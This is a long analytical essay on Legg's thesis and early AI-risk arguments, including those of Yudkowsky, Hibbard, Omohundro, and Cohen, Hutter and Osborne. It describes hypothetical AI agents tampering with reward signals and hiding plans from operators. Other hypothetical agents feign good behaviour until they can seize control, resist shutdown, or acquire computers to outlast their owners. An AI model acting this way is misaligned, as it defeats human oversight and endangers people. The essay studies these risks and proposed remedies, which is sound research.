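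Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, respond directly to Good's "unquestionably". They point out that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if another input, such as computing power, limits the process. They then work out how strong the feedback would have to be for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power for training stayed the same. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

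In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. The process sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, which is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The economists assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
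- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** If algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, AI systems gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests.
- **The effect of capability on research**, which is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the index. Nobody has measured this well, so call it x.

The condition is therefore 1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x must be more than about 0.15. That means each extra point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

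To estimate the real figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If 16 points produced a fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The economists also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining itself yet.

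This conclusion is quite sensitive to the inputs. The threefold annual improvement in algorithms is one of several estimates the economists list, and the highest is tenfold. Using tenfold and changing nothing else would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

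The economists expect capability to affect research more and more, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In one comparison they cite, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But AI systems may run out of easy improvements, or need ever larger experiments to find new ones. They may also get better at narrow tasks that are easy to check without getting better at everything else. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

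Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and 11 others, and it is far more cautious about predicting an intelligence explosion than the thesis's closing chapter. They call the role of self-improvement in reaching superintelligence "unclear". They say self-improvement may fizzle out fairly quickly, perhaps because people can't develop good enough tests of whether each new system is better. Even very fast artificial researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

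Genewein and colleagues think it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make almost no difference to the pace of research. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. A company with a capable artificial researcher could run 20 times as many copies of it within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more hardware.

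## What did Legg claim about a superintelligent machine's goals?

In the closing chapter, Legg claims almost nothing about a superintelligent machine's goals. He doesn't argue that it would be hostile or indifferent to people, resist being switched off, or try to gather resources. Later writers made these ideas so familiar that people today may read them into the chapter without noticing.

Legg makes only one remark relevant to goals in the closing chapter, in its last paragraph. He says more in Chapter 4, where he defines universal intelligence and has to explain where an agent's goal comes from.

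### "Power amplifies intention"

The last paragraph starts with the historian Lord Acton's 1887 remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thinks this has "a ring of truth" but may be too pessimistic about human nature. He thinks power is not good or evil in itself but lets whoever has it be either. In his words, "power amplifies intention". He writes that if anything ever approaches absolute power, a superintelligent machine would, because by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments.

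Legg doesn't say whose intention he means, but he may mean that of the people who build or own the machine. Acton was writing about powerful people, and Legg answers him with a comment about human nature. A page earlier, Legg says that machine intelligence could bring great wealth "if used constructively and safely", which suggests a tool with a user, and that enormous power brings enormous responsibility, which normally belongs to people.

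But Legg may also mean the machine's own intention. In his sentence about absolute power, the machine comes close to having that power and could achieve all those goals. On this reading, well-meaning builders aren't enough, because the outcome depends on the goal the machine actually pursues.

If the builders' intentions matter, people should worry about who controls the machine and what laws apply to them, but if the machine's intentions matter, someone has to work out how to give a machine a goal and check that it has the right one. The two readings are equivalent only if builders can give a machine exactly the goal they have in mind. In the closing chapter, Legg doesn't discuss how they might fail to do this.

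His slogan also changes Acton's point. Acton thought that power makes people's intentions worse, whereas Legg assumes that the intention stays the same and power enlarges its effects. But even when a machine's goal is fixed, more power can lead to quite different behaviour. A student who cares only about marks will study while the exam papers are locked away, but may stop studying once he has the key.

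### Who sets the goal?

Legg's definition of intelligence requires an agent to have some goal, but in Chapter 1 he deliberately leaves open what that goal is. Legg and Hutter write that a good definition should not be limited to any particular set of goals.

In Chapter 4, Legg considers having designers build a goal into the agent, but each agent would then have only one goal. He prefers to define the goal through rewards, so whoever specifies the environment also sets the goal. The same framework covers a person training a dog to do tricks and a controller keeping a nuclear reactor within safe limits.

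Later in the chapter, Legg replies to a dozen criticisms of universal intelligence, none of which is that a high-scoring agent might do harm. The closest is the complaint that an agent isn't really intelligent if it can't choose its own goals. He agrees that his agent can't choose its goals, since it tries to maximise the reward that the environment defines. He thinks this is "probably a good idea" for machines because "we want to be the ones defining what the machine's primary objective is".

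That is the closest Legg comes to a policy on machine goals, and it supports the reading that the builders' intention is what counts. He says there who should set the goal, but not which goal to set or what happens if the builders define it badly.

Legg also doubts that people choose their basic goals. Someone may decide to become a rock star or a scientist, but perhaps only because they inherited a drive for status that helped their ancestors reproduce. He suggests that even a suicide bomber may be acting on a drive for status that has got out of control. He says such ideas from evolutionary psychology are controversial and doesn't try to defend them.

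This is close to the distinction that later writers drew between final goals and instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else. A machine that sought only reward might similarly try to get money, or to stop people from turning it off, because both would lead to more reward. Legg made the points needed for this argument in 2008, but he applied them only to people. He could also have used the suicide bomber as a warning to designers, since a drive that evolved for one purpose leads to an act that defeats that purpose.

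Another of Legg's replies shows that his measure of intelligence largely leaves out ethics. When critics asked about consciousness, emotions, love and the soul, he answered that these are relevant only to the extent that they measurably affect an agent's performance. He would presumably have to say the same about kindness, which raises an agent's score only in environments that reward it.

### An open valve and a shut valve

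To see what the formula for universal intelligence implies, suppose a machine controls a valve in a dam. In one environment it gets a reward whenever the valve is open, and in another whenever the valve is shut. The reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total can't exceed 1. Suppose both environments have a complexity of 10 bits, so each has a weight of 1/1,024 in the formula.

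| Agent | Total reward if "open" pays | Total reward if "shut" pays | Added to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the valve | 1 | 0 | 1/1,024 |
| Always shuts the valve | 0 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Opens it first, then does whatever pays | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5/1,024 |

The agent in the bottom row opens the valve in the first cycle to see whether a reward arrives. If one does, it leaves the valve open and collects everything. If not, it shuts the valve and misses only the first 1/2. It scores higher than the other two agents because it can learn.

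Suppose that opening the valve floods a town. The numbers in the table stay the same, because the weights depend only on the length of the program needed to describe each environment, and the totals depend only on the rewards. An agent gets as much credit for learning to flood the town as for learning to protect it. A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at finding out what brings reward and doing it, but not that the result is good for anyone.

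A programmer can reverse any goal by adding a short instruction that gives reward exactly when the original program would not. The complexities of a goal and its opposite therefore never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. Good goals might, in principle, be simpler than bad ones and so carry more weight, but there is no obvious reason for the difference to favour them. Legg's example of the two unmarked doors has the same symmetry, but he doesn't draw a conclusion from it about good and bad goals.

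A much cleverer version of the agent that always opens the valve could be very good at keeping valves open, whatever people did to stop it, while still ignoring reward. Its universal intelligence could be low, because most environments reward something else. So a low score doesn't show that a machine is harmless either. Legg's one-sentence definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, seems to fit this machine much better than his formula does. He relies on that sentence when he writes about power in the closing chapter, so his warning can still cover such a machine.

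### From a definition to a danger

Legg doesn't give the arguments needed to get from the valve example to the conclusion that superintelligent machines could have any goal, or from there to the conclusion that most of them would be dangerous.

Legg's definition of intelligence doesn't mention any particular goals, but a definition doesn't show which machines are possible. The definition of height doesn't mention weight, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Someone could accept Legg's definition and still believe that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and act on it.

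The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, contradicts this belief. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He admits that the thesis is false taken literally, because a machine whose goal was to become much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the machine twenty years to look up. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

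Legg's first argument uses AIXI to generalise the valve example. Any goal that someone can measure can be turned into a signal that rewards an agent for achieving it. AIXI is in theory the best possible maximiser of any such signal. So for every measurable goal there is, at least in theory, an extremely intelligent agent that pursues it.

Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would share its goal. If the agent succeeds, the machine is possible. Whether it would succeed is the point in dispute, but Armstrong shows that an opponent who denies it has to claim that there is some goal for which a highly motivated society, with huge resources and a million years to work, could never build an efficient machine.

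Some philosophers think that reason limits an agent's goals. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and András Kornai, who takes that argument as a starting point for research on machine morality. Armstrong doesn't try to refute them on their own terms. He also says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for machines people could actually build, but don't prove it. He thinks it is mainly useful to designers as a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals.

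Even if Armstrong is right, most goals could still be harmless. A machine might have the goal of proving theorems and use only one computer. The claim that most goals would be dangerous needs two further premises, that machines with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power and resources, and that they would take them at people's expense. Armstrong mentions that many writers expect machines to seek the same means, citing Omohundro (2008), but he leaves this aside to concentrate on final goals. Legg doesn't argue for either premise in the closing chapter.

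The AIXI argument also has a weakness that matters for safety. It equates getting reward when the valve is open with having the goal of keeping the valve open. These differ if the agent can find another way to get the reward.

### The "perfect" drug

Legg notices this possibility in Chapter 4, while answering critics who said it was unrealistic to assume that the total reward from an environment has a limit. He grants that reward for particular agents is not built into the universe, and says that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. People make that interpretation inside their own bodies, for example when they feel pain after touching something hot. That raises the question of whether reward should be part of the agent.

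Legg thinks an agent shouldn't have complete control over its rewards. If it did, he writes, the perfect agent "could simply give itself constant maximum reward", and the framework would become meaningless. He compares this to a person taking the "perfect" drug. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitors the environment and assigns rewards, but for simplicity he makes this system part of the environment.

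This is enough for a mathematical definition. But in practice the goal system would be a physical thing, such as a sensor, a computer or a person at a keyboard, and an agent that can act on its environment may be able to reach it. Legg doesn't address this problem in the thesis, but he returned to it in a 2017 paper with Hutter and three others, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

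Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the more general problem of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits any flaw in its rewards. For example, if the dam's operators reward the machine each time the valve opens, it may open and shut the valve repeatedly. The sensor still works properly in this case, so the operators can fix the problem by choosing a better reward. If the machine rewires the sensor, a better reward won't help, and the operators need a design that keeps the machine from controlling the signal.

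In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the problem with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent change the observations it receives from the environment. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains their argument. The agent can use the box to see a reward of 1 in every cycle, which is more than the average reward it would get without the box. So an agent that maximises reward will use the box if it is confident enough that the box exists. AIXI is a special case of such an agent.

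Ring and Orseau argue that agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations, or try to predict what they will observe, would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, presumably because the box cuts it off from anything new. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

An agent that deludes itself is useless to its owners, but it isn't obviously a threat to anyone. The delusion box therefore doesn't explain the nightmare scenario that Legg leaves undescribed, because that scenario requires the agent to have a reason to interfere with people.

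### Why an agent might seize its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter (the inventor of AIXI) and Osborne begin their argument with an ambiguity in what an agent can learn from reward. Suppose an operator types in a reward whenever a valve is open. The agent may conclude that the open valve produces the reward, or that a signal from the keyboard does. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and it can test which is right only by sending the signal without opening the valve. Even if the agent first guesses what the operator meant, it has a reason to try the experiment.

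Some invented numbers show how strong that reason can be. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.9 per cycle from honest work, because the valve sometimes sticks, and it cares equally about the next 1,000 cycles. Honest work earns 900. Tampering with the keyboard costs one cycle's reward, and if it works, the agent earns 1 in each of the remaining 999 cycles. If it fails, the agent goes back to work and earns 899.1. With a probability p that tampering works, the expected total is

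999p + 899.1(1 − p) = 899.1 + 99.9p.

This is more than 900 if p is above about 0.9%. So the agent tries tampering even if it is 99% sure that it won't work, as long as it loses no more than one cycle's reward by failing. If the operator would respond to a failed attempt by shutting the agent down permanently, the agent would get no reward after failing, and p would have to be above about 90%. An agent that seeks reward then has a reason to hide its plans or stop the operator from responding.

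*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes this next step. An agent that maximises its total future reward has to keep receiving the reward signal, so its best plan includes preventing people from turning it off or undoing the tampering. It might behave well just to avoid suspicion until it could take control. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

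In this argument, both agents would end up protecting the signal, whether the operator wanted the valve open or shut. The threat comes from the method of giving the machine its goal, the same method Legg uses throughout the thesis.

The argument depends on several assumptions about the agent, each of which could fail:

- It is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
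- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and sees the value of an experiment that may pay off later.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
- Testing the other explanation costs it little.
- Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of reaching the reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this is false for a system restricted to a few simple actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
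- It can beat the people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The prediction of catastrophe depends mostly on the last two assumptions. A weak agent may have every incentive to seize its reward but be unable to. The assumptions are much easier to accept for a machine that is superintelligent in Legg's sense.

### Would AIXI protect itself?

Self-preservation is less straightforward in the mathematics. The probabilities AIXI assigns to what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. After death, the agent's reward counts as 0.

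If rewards run from 0 to 1, as they do in Legg's framework, death is never better than staying alive, so the agent tries to survive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best available outcome and the agent seeks it. The same subtraction wouldn't change the choices of an agent that can't die. Whether AIXI resists being turned off can therefore depend on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. The danger remains, because an agent that destroys itself is useless and designers would normally choose the 0 to 1 scale.

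AIXI is also an imperfect guide to any real machine because the theory treats it as separate from its environment. Real agents are part of the world they act on, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, and that world may contain other agents like them. AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to define such failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI. A real machine might therefore understand better than AIXI that its own hardware is vulnerable, which could make it more inclined to protect itself.

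### Can designers remove the incentive?

Several proposals change what the agent tries to maximise. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent won't delude itself if its goal refers to its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants the valve open gains nothing by covering the sensor, because the valve would still be shut in its model. The designer then has to find the valve in a model the agent has learned, which may be far too complicated for a person to follow. An agent that learns its goal from human values might also change the people it learns from. Hibbard proposes having it judge future outcomes by the values of people at a different time, such as before it acted.

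Everitt, Kumar and Hutter suggest in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function. Suppose that function rewards an open valve, and the agent considers rewriting the function to give the maximum reward for doing nothing. The agent would then neglect the valve, which is a bad result by its current function, so it has no reason to make the change. It could still feed the unchanged function false information, and preventing that takes a further design principle.

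Cohen and colleagues consider other remedies and have concerns about each. An agent could imitate people instead of seeking reward, infer what people want from their behaviour, avoid risks, or pick at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. It could also be short-sighted. With the numbers used above, an agent that counted only its next ten rewards would gain nothing by tampering, even if it were certain to succeed, because it would earn 9 either way. But it would be bad at any job whose results take longer than ten cycles.

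Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the more basic objection that trained systems may not pursue reward. AIXI seeks reward by definition, but training a neural network with rewards only makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained network needn't represent reward or plan to get it. A network trained on the dam might keep the valve open out of something like habit.

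If that is right, the results about AIXI don't transfer directly to today's AI systems. But it also weakens Legg's assurance that people can define a machine's primary objective by defining its reward. The same rewards could produce a network that keeps valves open, one that pleases its user, or one that seeks the reward signal, and all three could behave identically throughout training.

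## How did the Singularity Institute's case differ from Legg's?

Legg warns of a "nightmare scenario" but doesn't explain how a superintelligent machine would bring one about. The Singularity Institute had been publishing an explanation since 2001. Its research fellow, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a machine could have almost any goal, that designers could easily give it a slightly wrong one, and that by the time they noticed, the machine might be too powerful to correct. He concluded that people had to solve the problem of a machine's goals before building it.

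Yudkowsky's explanation changed over the years. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that would make an AI benevolent and how its psychology might differ from a person's. But he recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2002 he was still imagining improved versions of the human mind. He stopped doing this while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without a mind. In June 2006 he told people to link to a new chapter instead of the 2001 work, and called the chapter the standard introduction to Friendly AI.

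*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is the fullest statement of the Institute's case from the years when Legg was writing his thesis. Yudkowsky (2006) dated the draft 31 August 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as a chapter in a book on global catastrophes co-edited by Nick Bostrom.

### Minds that need not resemble ours

People usually predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. Yudkowsky explains that this works among humans because complex traits evolve only if they spread through nearly the whole species. That is why people in every known culture feel anger, fear and joy, and show them with the same facial expressions. If a complex trait needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. The genes would rarely be useful together, so natural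 selection couldn't build much on them.

An AI has no such ancestry. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy a tiny dot, and says that two AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. His blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* repeats the argument and compares the term "AI" to a single name for all things except ducks. There is therefore no general answer to what "AIs" will want.

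Knowing this doesn't stop people from picturing machines as human. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they had him finish one task before starting the next. Another group made the same mistake about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, though less often.

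Yudkowsky's argument counts against confident pessimism as much as against optimism. A superintelligence could bake a city-sized cheesecake, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also have to want to bake them. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in the arguments that an AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could. Legg avoids this mistake because he says only that the machine could bring either wealth or a nightmare, but he doesn't explain what would decide between them.

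Legg and Yudkowsky have similar ideas of what intelligence does. Yudkowsky writes about "optimization processes", systems that steer the future towards a small set of outcomes. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, and he can't predict any of the turns but can predict where they will end up. Legg also defines his agent by what it achieves, not by how it thinks, and neither description specifies the goal.

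The argument's weakness is that knowing which minds are possible doesn't show which ones people are likely to build. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made this objection in a 2010 essay on what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". A mind picked at random might well be dangerous, but designers can build one they partly understand, teach it and watch how it behaves. If they built a safe mind half the time, the risk of building an unsafe one would be one half, even if only one possible mind in a billion were safe.

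### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky replies that designers who aim at a good goal can easily miss. They can fail philosophically, by choosing a goal that wouldn't benefit anyone even if the machine achieved it. They can also fail technically, by writing a program that doesn't do what they think it does.

He illustrates technical failure with a story that he admits may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then correctly classified another 100 new photographs, but in the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

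Yudkowsky was criticising Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines should learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that designers should make this happiness the machines' goal. He asked whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. While the machine is weak, the easiest way for it to make people smile is to do useful work for them, but pictures may be easier once it can manufacture anything. Its behaviour would therefore look fine throughout testing and change only after the machine had become too powerful for anyone to stop.

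In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction, arguing that Yudkowsky assumed a machine clever enough to take over a galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one particular algorithm. He named Legg and Hutter among the respected researchers who used the framework.

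Hibbard is right about recognition, but a machine can know the difference between pictures and people without caring about it. In Yudkowsky's example, the designers fix the goal early, using a recogniser that counts some pictures as faces. The machine may later understand that they meant living people, but it has no reason to act on this unless they have also made it care what they meant. Similarly, a person can take a drug knowing that it gives pleasure without any achievement.

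A better defence of Hibbard's plan is that designers could keep correcting the recogniser as the machine improves. By 2004 he had changed the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness. He also says in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) that he expects the machine and humanity to keep interacting. Continued correction would catch many mistakes while people could still overrule the machine, but it would be less reliable later, because a superintelligent machine might find ways to make people agree with it.

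Legg's framework is open to a similar criticism. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI whose users press a reward button when they are pleased with it, and says the AI might cover the solar system with equipment for storing ever larger totals of reward. The part about ever larger totals doesn't apply to Legg's agents, because the total reward in his measure can't exceed 1. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later analysed the same basic problem.

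### What should the machine want?

Even with perfect technique, someone would have to decide what the machine is for. Yudkowsky starts with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A follows his instruction but doesn't give him what he wants.

Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition. It should take much less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it do something. If people's wishes turn out to be too confused to predict, the AI should leave the problem for later, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

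Hibbard doubted that the wishes would agree. Even a perfect prediction gives a range of possible futures, and there may be no single set of wishes that fits them all. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, since he wanted a failed attempt to "fail visibly and safely". But as Hibbard pointed out, a safe failure wouldn't stop somebody else from building a superintelligent machine with a different goal.

### How sudden could it be?

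Yudkowsky and Legg both take the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good, but Yudkowsky says much more about why it might be sudden. His main analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi calculated that k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

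When k is near 1, a small difference in it has a large effect. If k is 0.9994, a thousand fissions dwindle to two or three after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.0006, they grow to about 400,000. The physicists had been adding material at a steady pace, but the reaction became self-sustaining only when k reached 1. Yudkowsky thinks AI research could similarly make slow progress for decades until each improvement to a program leads, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement.

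The analogy shows that steady work can produce a sudden result, but not that work on AI will do so. Splitting some uranium atoms doesn't make the rest harder to split, at least over a short period, whereas the easiest improvements to a program may run out. k might then start above 1 and fall below it after a few rounds. The condition Cunningham and colleagues derived in 2026 is a threshold of the same kind.

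Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting a jump. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', but humans can do vastly more. A promising prototype might also attract another $100 million, which could buy a thousand times as much computing power. Legg similarly claims that a much larger machine will "for sure" follow the first successful demonstration. Yudkowsky is more careful about what the extra hardware would achieve, because he doubts that a thousand times as much would bring anything like a thousand times the intelligence.

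He considers sharp jumps the most likely outcome, but he won't give a narrow range of estimates. He also thinks assuming a large jump is the cautious choice, and says a plan shouldn't fail disastrously if progress is slow.

The speed of self-improvement was already in dispute in 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard reports Goertzel's suggestion that it was a key difference between him and the Institute. The best-known debate about it, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, took place in blog posts in late 2008, after Legg had defended his thesis. Hanson was sceptical that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else. The Institute collected the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

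### Friendliness first

If the jump in intelligence could be sudden, programmers can't count on switching a bad machine off or rewriting it. Yudkowsky says they should assume that it can read and change all its own code and take control of any reward button. Whatever other protections they use, they need a machine that doesn't want to harm people.

Some critics told Yudkowsky that giving an AI good intentions was hopeless because a powerful AI could remove them. He replies that being able to change a goal isn't a reason to change it. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. A machine that cared about people would have a similar reason to leave its goals alone.

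The AI might still change its goals by accident while rewriting its code. As a possible solution, Yudkowsky describes how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors, which they can't repair after they sell it. A person chooses the main steps of a mathematical proof, and a computer fills in the details and checks them. A checked proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. An AI that could design a change and prove that it preserved the goals might rewrite itself many times without altering them.

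Hibbard objected that Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. He also cited Roger Penrose's claim that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than humans. Penrose's claim is very controversial, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that the particular statement a designer needs is unprovable. Yudkowsky similarly points out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly, but engineers can build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they understand.

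Hibbard's complaint that the Institute hadn't published any details of its planned proof is harder to answer. Legg also doubted anyone could prove that an AI was Friendly.

Yudkowsky and Legg both conclude that work should start early, Legg because he thinks society is slow to settle ethical questions, and Yudkowsky because he thinks the necessary mathematics will take years and nobody can rely on a long warning. Yudkowsky's reason leads to a more specific research programme, because mathematicians can begin work on goals that survive self-modification. But that work is useful only if future machines have goals that a designer can write down, whereas Legg's advice to think about the consequences doesn't depend on how the machines work.

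### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gives a reason why even harmless-looking goals could make a machine dangerous. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless designers explicitly counteract them. He says the machines will try to understand and improve themselves, turn their goals into precise measures of success, and usually protect those goals from change. They will also try to prevent others from harming them, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently.

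Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It proves one a day on one computer, and its owners plan to switch it off after 100 days. These are its options:

| Plan | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Work on one computer until day 100 | 100 |
| Spend 10 days getting nine more computers, then work until day 100 | 900 |
| Do the same, but also keep running until day 1,000 | 9,900 |

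The machine would seek power and survival only because both help it prove more theorems. A machine whose goal is to open valves or make people smile could also have reason to seek them as a means to its goal. Later writers called this argument instrumental convergence. Legg left it out, although his nightmare scenario depends on it.

The argument might fail if the goal is to prove exactly 50 theorems, because the machine can finish on day 50 with one computer and gains little by resisting its owners. It might also fail if getting more computers carries a high risk that the owners will shut the machine down, since working quietly may then be the better plan. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. That is plausible when a machine needs people's cooperation, but less so when it is far stronger than anyone it might cooperate with.

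According to Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he presented the paper in Memphis on 3 March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Legg defended his thesis more than three months later but doesn't mention the paper in the risk section. The paper gives Omohundro's affiliation as Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, the same city as the Singularity Institute, but he wasn't writing as a member of the Institute's staff. The similarity between his conclusions and Yudkowsky's doesn't show that he reached them independently.

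### Do the builders' intentions matter?

Legg's slogan "power amplifies intention" can be read as a claim about the intentions of a machine's builders. Yudkowsky says almost the opposite. He writes that until someone solves the technical problem, a designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". He repeated the point during the debate with Hanson, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, saying that good intentions are common and easy to have. He argues that a sentence like "make people happy" can't express the values a machine needs, and that testing isn't enough to guarantee that it has learned them.

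Hibbard thought this overlooked politics. He predicted that the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers belonging to wealthy organisations, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would build them to seek profit, and governments to seek political and military power. The Institute's guidelines used words like "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so these organisations could interpret them to suit themselves. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development.

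Yudkowsky had expected any rules Congress passed to be "completely unworkable", according to Hibbard's quotation from *Creating Friendly AI*. His 2006 chapter is less dismissive. He still wouldn't rely on limits on supercomputers, because a laptop would be just as fast a few years later, but he says he wouldn't try hard to oppose them. He can also imagine laws that require researchers to report how they intend to make their AIs Friendly, if no single bad machine could cause a global catastrophe.

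Hibbard returned to the subject in 2005 and argued that the Institute couldn't avoid politics even if it built the first true AI. He wrote that the American government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He cited as a precedent the case of George Davida, a computer scientist whose encryption work the government had suppressed after he applied for a patent in 1977.

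The disagreement depends on the state of the technology, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the outcome is good only if the builders mean well and the machine adopts the goal they intend.

| Chance that the machine adopts the intended goal | Good outcome if 50% of builders mean well | Good outcome if 90% mean well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% |

Hibbard and Yudkowsky could both be right about different periods. When the technique hardly ever works, better intentions make little difference, and Yudkowsky's word "irrelevant" is only a slight exaggeration. When it usually works, who owns the machine may be the most important question. Laws might help in both periods, since a government can require technical work as well as good intentions.

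Hibbard's prediction about ownership has held up well, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 run in expensive data centres that large companies own or rent. Yudkowsky called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers were what made AI possible. But he also warned that more computing power would let people build AI with less understanding of how it worked, which describes fairly well how developers came to train today's neural networks.

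### The two cases side by side

The table compares Legg's risk section with the Institute's writings up to 2008.

| | Legg | The Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | A machine with enormous power, which could serve good or bad ends | A powerful machine with a goal its designers didn't mean to give it |
| Machine's goals | Silent on which goals are likely | Could be almost anything; concern for people has to be designed in |
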